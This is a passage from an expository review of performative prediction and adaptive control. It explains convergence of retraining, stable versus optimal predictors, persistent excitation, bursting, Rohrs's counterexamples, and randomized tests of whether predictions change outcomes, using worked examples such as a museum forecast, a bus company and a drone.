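| Updated on the policy's paths, chosen evenly | 84.8% |
| Updated on the policy's paths, favouring new and difficult ones | 88.3% |

In tests on recorded routes, a policy that had only imitated the recordings succeeded 67.9% of the time. Xie and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot, but they report only example journeys.

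The predictions themselves improved less. After 19 rounds, the average pixel error had fallen by 4.8% on recorded paths and 3.2% on the policy's paths, and a measure of visual difference had fallen by about 7% on both. Ordinary updates on the recorded paths produced most of the reduction in visual difference but did not raise the success rate. As in the planning experiments, a small change in average prediction error was a poor indicator of how useful the model was for choosing actions.

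Using real video also limits what the world model can learn from the loop. The video shows what followed the recorded path, so it only approximates what would follow the policy's slightly different path. If the policy takes a wrong turn that appears in no recording, the world model gets no example of what happens next. All the recordings were made before training began, so nothing the robot did during training could change them.

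## When acting on a model changes the data it learns from

Data about people are often less fixed than RIWANav's recordings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a side road is the fastest way home. The drivers fill the road, and the prediction becomes wrong. Acting on a model can also make its data less informative, because a controller that always reacts the same way never produces data on what a different reaction would do.

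### A forecast that changes its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of feedback with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear once people use a model with parameters θ. Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining, which means choosing the model that best fits the data produced under the previous model.

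Suppose a museum publishes a forecast θ of its visitors per hour, and the forecast affects how many people come. The average number of visitors is

10 + eθ

Here e is positive if people seek crowds and negative if they avoid them. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + eθ.

| e | Successive forecasts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
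| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | swings back and forth, settling at about 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |

A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its use produces. In the first row, the stable forecast is 20 people an hour. It is right on average, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that only 10 would come if the forecast were zero.

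Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data react weakly enough. Their condition involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model, measured by how far probability has to move.
- The smoothness β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or a data point changes.
- The strong convexity γ is the slowest rate at which that slope rises as the model moves.

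If the model changes by Δ, the data move by at most εΔ. At the old best fit, the slope of the average loss was zero, and it is now at most βεΔ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the new best fit is at most (εβ/γ)Δ away from the old one. Retraining is therefore a contraction if

ε < γ/β

For squared error, β equals γ, so the museum's forecasts converge if e is between −1 and 1. Convergence can still be slow. Closing 99% of the initial gap between the museum's forecast and the stable one takes 7 retrainings when e = 0.5 and 90 when e = 0.95.

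The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. If the museum can hold only 100 visitors an hour, the forecasts with e = 1.2 rise to 100 and stop. But Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. With a loss that is smooth but not strongly convex, even a very weak reaction can make the model alternate between two values forever.

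### When the stable predictor is a bad one

A stable model has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that the stable model produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. For the museum, the same model is both stable and optimal, because the forecast changes the average number of visitors but not the random variation around it.

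The stable and optimal predictions differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues about a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that for one group of people, the chance of "yes" is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The other group is the mirror image. The stable prediction for the first group is 75%, which is also the true chance once people have reacted. The optimal prediction is 83%, which is biased because the true chance is then only 77%. It still has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the outcome itself less uncertain.

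The gap can be much larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model can be the worst of all the available models. Their example is abstract, but it works for a bus company that can run up to 10 buses. Running θ buses costs θ²/2, and each bus earns z. A more frequent service attracts more passengers, so z = 0.8θ. The loss is cost minus revenue:

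θ²/2 − θz

With 10 buses, each earns 8 and the company makes a profit of 30. If the company treats those earnings as fixed, it will estimate from its data that running 8 buses would raise the profit to 32. But after the cut, each bus earns only 6.4 and the profit falls to 19.2. Retraining on the new data lowers the estimated best number to 6.4 buses, and the service keeps shrinking towards zero buses, which is the stable choice but also the least profitable.

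In this example, the stable model has the highest loss whenever ε is above γ/(2β), which is half the limit for convergence. When ε is between these two limits, retraining reliably converges to the worst model. Miller and colleagues also prove that when ε is below γ/(2β), and under a further condition on how the data respond, the loss after people react is convex, so standard search methods can find the optimum.

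They propose estimating the distribution map first and then optimising with it. If the bus company compares its earnings from running 8 buses with its earnings from running 10, it can work out that z = 0.8θ and that the profit is 0.3θ², so it should run all 10. This method requires trying more than one model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model's own data are enough to check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative.

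### Strong reactions and outside changes

Above the convergence limit, retraining can miss a stable model, and finding one with any other algorithm is hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just past the limit, the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers think efficient methods for such problems are unlikely to exist. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. It is a worst-case result for models with many parameters. With one parameter, as in the museum example, a line of algebra gives the stable model.

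Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a random mixture of models. They start from no-regret algorithms, which update a model after each observation. In the long run, the average loss of such an algorithm is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, even if an opponent chooses each observation after seeing the current model. A population that reacts to the model is one such opponent. Farina and Perdomo prove that, if losses are bounded, picking at random among the models the algorithm has produced is stable however people react. This means that, on the data the mixture produces, no single model would do better by more than the algorithm's average regret (the gap between its average loss and that of the best single model in hindsight), which shrinks towards zero.

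Suppose a school gives a student extra help only if their predicted chance of graduating is at most 50%, and the student graduates only with that help. No single prediction is stable. Retraining on the latest outcome gives predictions of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which are wrong every time. Retraining on all past outcomes, which is a no-regret algorithm here, gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and approaches 0.5. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, the lowest possible in this case.

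The result does not solve the bus company's problem, because a stable mixture is best only for the data it produces. If the company averaged over all its past earnings, it would still shrink the service towards zero, but more slowly.

Real data also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of the data comes from an outside source that does not react to the model but may change with time. Retraining then contracts by a factor of

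(1 − α)εβ/γ

so unresponsive data help it converge. With e = 1.2, the museum's forecasts grow without limit. If a quarter of the visitors ignore the forecast and average 10 an hour, the overall average becomes 10 + 0.9θ, and the forecasts settle at 100.

The stable forecast now moves whenever the outside source does. If the average for the visitors who ignore the forecast rises by 1, the stable forecast rises by 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using the stable model at every moment, is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well if the outside source changes slowly, but if the source keeps changing sharply, each retrained model can already be out of date. In their simulations of credit scoring, a larger outside share reduced the extra loss when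 the outside source was constant and increased it when the source changed at random.

### What steady control hides

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that the more a model's predictions change a population, the less the model can learn from that population's data. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false, so the model looks accurate on the sample but is wrong about the population.

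Control engineers have long known a simpler version of this problem. Let y be a drone's distance above its target height and u the correction that its controller applies. The next distance is

y′ = ay + bu

Suppose the true values are a = 1.2, so that errors grow by 20% per step without correction, and b = 1. The controller always applies u = −ky with a gain k of 0.9. Substituting this gives

y′ = (a − bk)y = 0.3y

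The drone returns quickly to its target height, but its flight records can be used to establish only that a − 0.9b = 0.3. Any pair of values that satisfies this equation, such as a = 0.48 and b = 0.2, fits the records as well as the true pair. More records do not help, because u is always exactly −0.9 times y. Similarly, the factory robot could not separate colour from weight because the two always changed together.

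An engineer might use the false model to design a controller that removes the whole error in one step, which requires 0.48 − 0.2k = 0, or k = 2.4. On the real drone, the error is instead multiplied by 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2 at each step, so the drone swings above and below its target by ever larger amounts. The model was accurate on all the past data but failed as soon as the engineer used it to change the controller. The first few swings would reveal the mistake, since the new data give a − 2.4b = −1.2. Combined with the equation from the past data, this has only one solution, a = 1.2 and b = 1.

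A bank has the same problem if it uses a fixed formula to set interest rates from customer data. It cannot tell from its records how much of the risk comes from the customer and how much the higher rate adds. Including the interest rate in the model doesn't help unless similar customers have paid different rates.

### Excitation and bursting

Engineers describe data that are informative enough as persistently exciting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the formal definition. Let φ be the list of measured signals, here (y, u). There must be a window length T and a positive number α such that in every window

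sum of (c·φ)² ≥ α

for every direction c of length 1. (This is the version for discrete steps, and the original has an integral.) In other words, no combination of the signals may stay close to zero for long. Under the drone's fixed controller, 0.9y + u is always exactly zero, so the condition fails.

An adaptive controller estimates a and b while it runs and adjusts its gain to match. Persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to reach the true values. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), though, many adaptive controllers don't need it to guarantee that a system will follow its target. They only have to get the system's motion right, which they can do with many wrong pairs of a and b.

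The missing information matters when there is noise. Once the drone is steady, y and u are both close to zero, so almost any estimates fit the data and small disturbances can shift them. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps the drone stable, so the drift goes unnoticed at first. If the estimates drift far enough for the gain to pass 2.2, the drone begins to swing. The swings produce informative data, so the estimates recover and the drone steadies until they drift too far again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) found such behaviour in several widely used estimation algorithms.

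### Rohrs's counterexamples

Adaptive control had a more serious problem when the real system had fast dynamics that the model left out, such as vibrations in a frame. The stability proofs of the late 1970s assumed that engineers knew the structure of the system, including how it responded at high frequencies. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the algorithms could become unstable when this assumption was false.

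The failure comes from the rule for adjusting the gain, which changes it in proportion to the error times a measured signal. Suppose a disturbance adds the same oscillation, with an amplitude of 0.1 and a frequency of ω, to both the error and the signal. Their product is then 0.01·sin²(ωt), which is never negative and averages 0.005. If the gain changes by this product each second, it rises by 18 in an hour. It keeps rising until it is high enough to excite the fast dynamics, and the system becomes unstable. Even a constant disturbance can cause this. In their analysis, an oscillating target can too, but only at certain frequencies.

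Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every real system has some unmodelled dynamics and disturbance. They proved that the gain could grow without limit. Their argument that this growth leads to instability was partly heuristic, and they supported it with simulations.

Too little excitation worsens both the drone's problem of ambiguous data and the separate problem of fast dynamics missing from the model. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that weak excitation plays a major role in failures involving missing dynamics. When the informative part of a signal is weak, disturbances make up most of the error, so the controller adapts to the disturbances.

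### Probing and robust adaptation

One remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. If the drone's controller adds a small random push v to each correction, the next error becomes 0.3y + bv. With y = 1 and v = 0.5, the true model predicts 0.8 and the false one 0.4, so a single push can be enough to tell them apart if there is little noise. However, the pushes keep the drone from staying exactly at its target height. If their typical size is 0.1, the drone is about 0.1 away on average.

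Probing also works for predictors. The museum could choose at random each day whether to publish a forecast of 18 or 22 visitors. It would get averages of 19 and 21 visitors, respectively, and could work out that e = 0.5. Lee and Zrnic analyse a similar method, which uses two slightly different models on two halves of a population and moves towards the one with the lower loss.

Robust adaptation instead limits the damage that wrong estimates can do. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) used projection, which keeps the adjusted parameters within preset limits. They proved that projection keeps a one-variable system bounded, whatever target it has to follow, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's case. Many earlier remedies worked only near the desired behaviour or needed persistent excitation.

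In the drone example, suppose engineers know that b lies between 0.5 and 2. The highest gain they could then design from any model that fits the flight records is 1.5, and with that gain the real error still shrinks by 70% per step. The data remain ambiguous, but none of the models that fit them leads to an unstable design. The method requires knowing safe limits beforehand, and a bounded system can still follow its target poorly.

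### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A good model gives different predictions to people who would have had different outcomes anyway, so comparing outcomes for people with high and low predictions cannot show whether the predictions had any effect. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) therefore assign predictions at random and compare the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. Researchers can run this test before training a model.

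If the outcome occurs with probability p under one prediction and q under the other, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

people for a test at the usual 5% level. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 98 people per group, while telling 10% from 11% takes about 7,200. Even these numbers are optimistic. The formula gives the size at which a typical result just reaches significance, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. A test that detects it 80% of the time needs roughly twice as many people.

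The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a prediction of success encourages half of a class and makes the other half careless, the class average may not change. The test can also take years to give a result when outcomes, such as loan defaults, are slow to appear.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made to study such effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. For part of the data, the site had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but showed no sign of affecting them in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was negligible, with a correlation of 0.004. In random samples of 100,000 from the men's records, the test detected it only about half the time.

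This is a real effect from a randomised design, but position on a page is only a proxy for a prediction. The result shows that how a system presents its recommendations can slightly change the clicks it records, but not whether retraining on those clicks would improve or worsen the recommendations.

### How much of the evidence comes from the field

Most experiments on performative prediction combine real records with simulated reactions. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data and a formula to simulate how loan applicants would change their details. Lee and Zrnic also simulated reactions with a formula, starting from the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Such experiments can test whether an algorithm works under a given reaction, but not whether people react that way.

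Farina and Perdomo cite field evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where a model predicts each student's chance of graduating and schools can offer help to those below a cutoff. An earlier study found that students just below the cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it. Students just on either side of a cutoff are usually similar, so the difference suggests that the help changed the outcome. Farina and Perdomo give neither the size of the difference nor a margin of error, so readers cannot judge the strength of the effect from their account alone.

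| Evidence | Records | Reaction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues | real | simulated |
| Credit scoring, Lee and Zrnic | real, used to fit a distribution | simulated |
| Fashion site, Gower-Winter and Krempl | real | measured, with random placement |
| Wisconsin schools, cited by Farina and Perdomo | real | measured at a cutoff |

Neither measured case follows a complete loop, in which a new model learns from the changed outcomes and then changes outcomes again.

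For policing, Perdomo and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not measure it. A forecast of high crime in an area sends more police there, which may deter crime and make the forecast too high. More police may also record offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make the forecast look right. Police records alone cannot separate these effects. That would take a measure of crime that does not depend on where the police go, such as a survey of victims.

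The medical examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* are also illustrations. A warning that a patient is likely to return to hospital can lead to extra care that prevents the return, so a useful warning looks like a false alarm in the data. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. Researchers could measure these effects by issuing predictions at random, but withdrawing treatment at random would be unethical. Where hospitals act on a fixed cutoff, researchers could compare patients just above and just below it, as in the Wisconsin study, although this would measure the effect only for patients near the cutoff.
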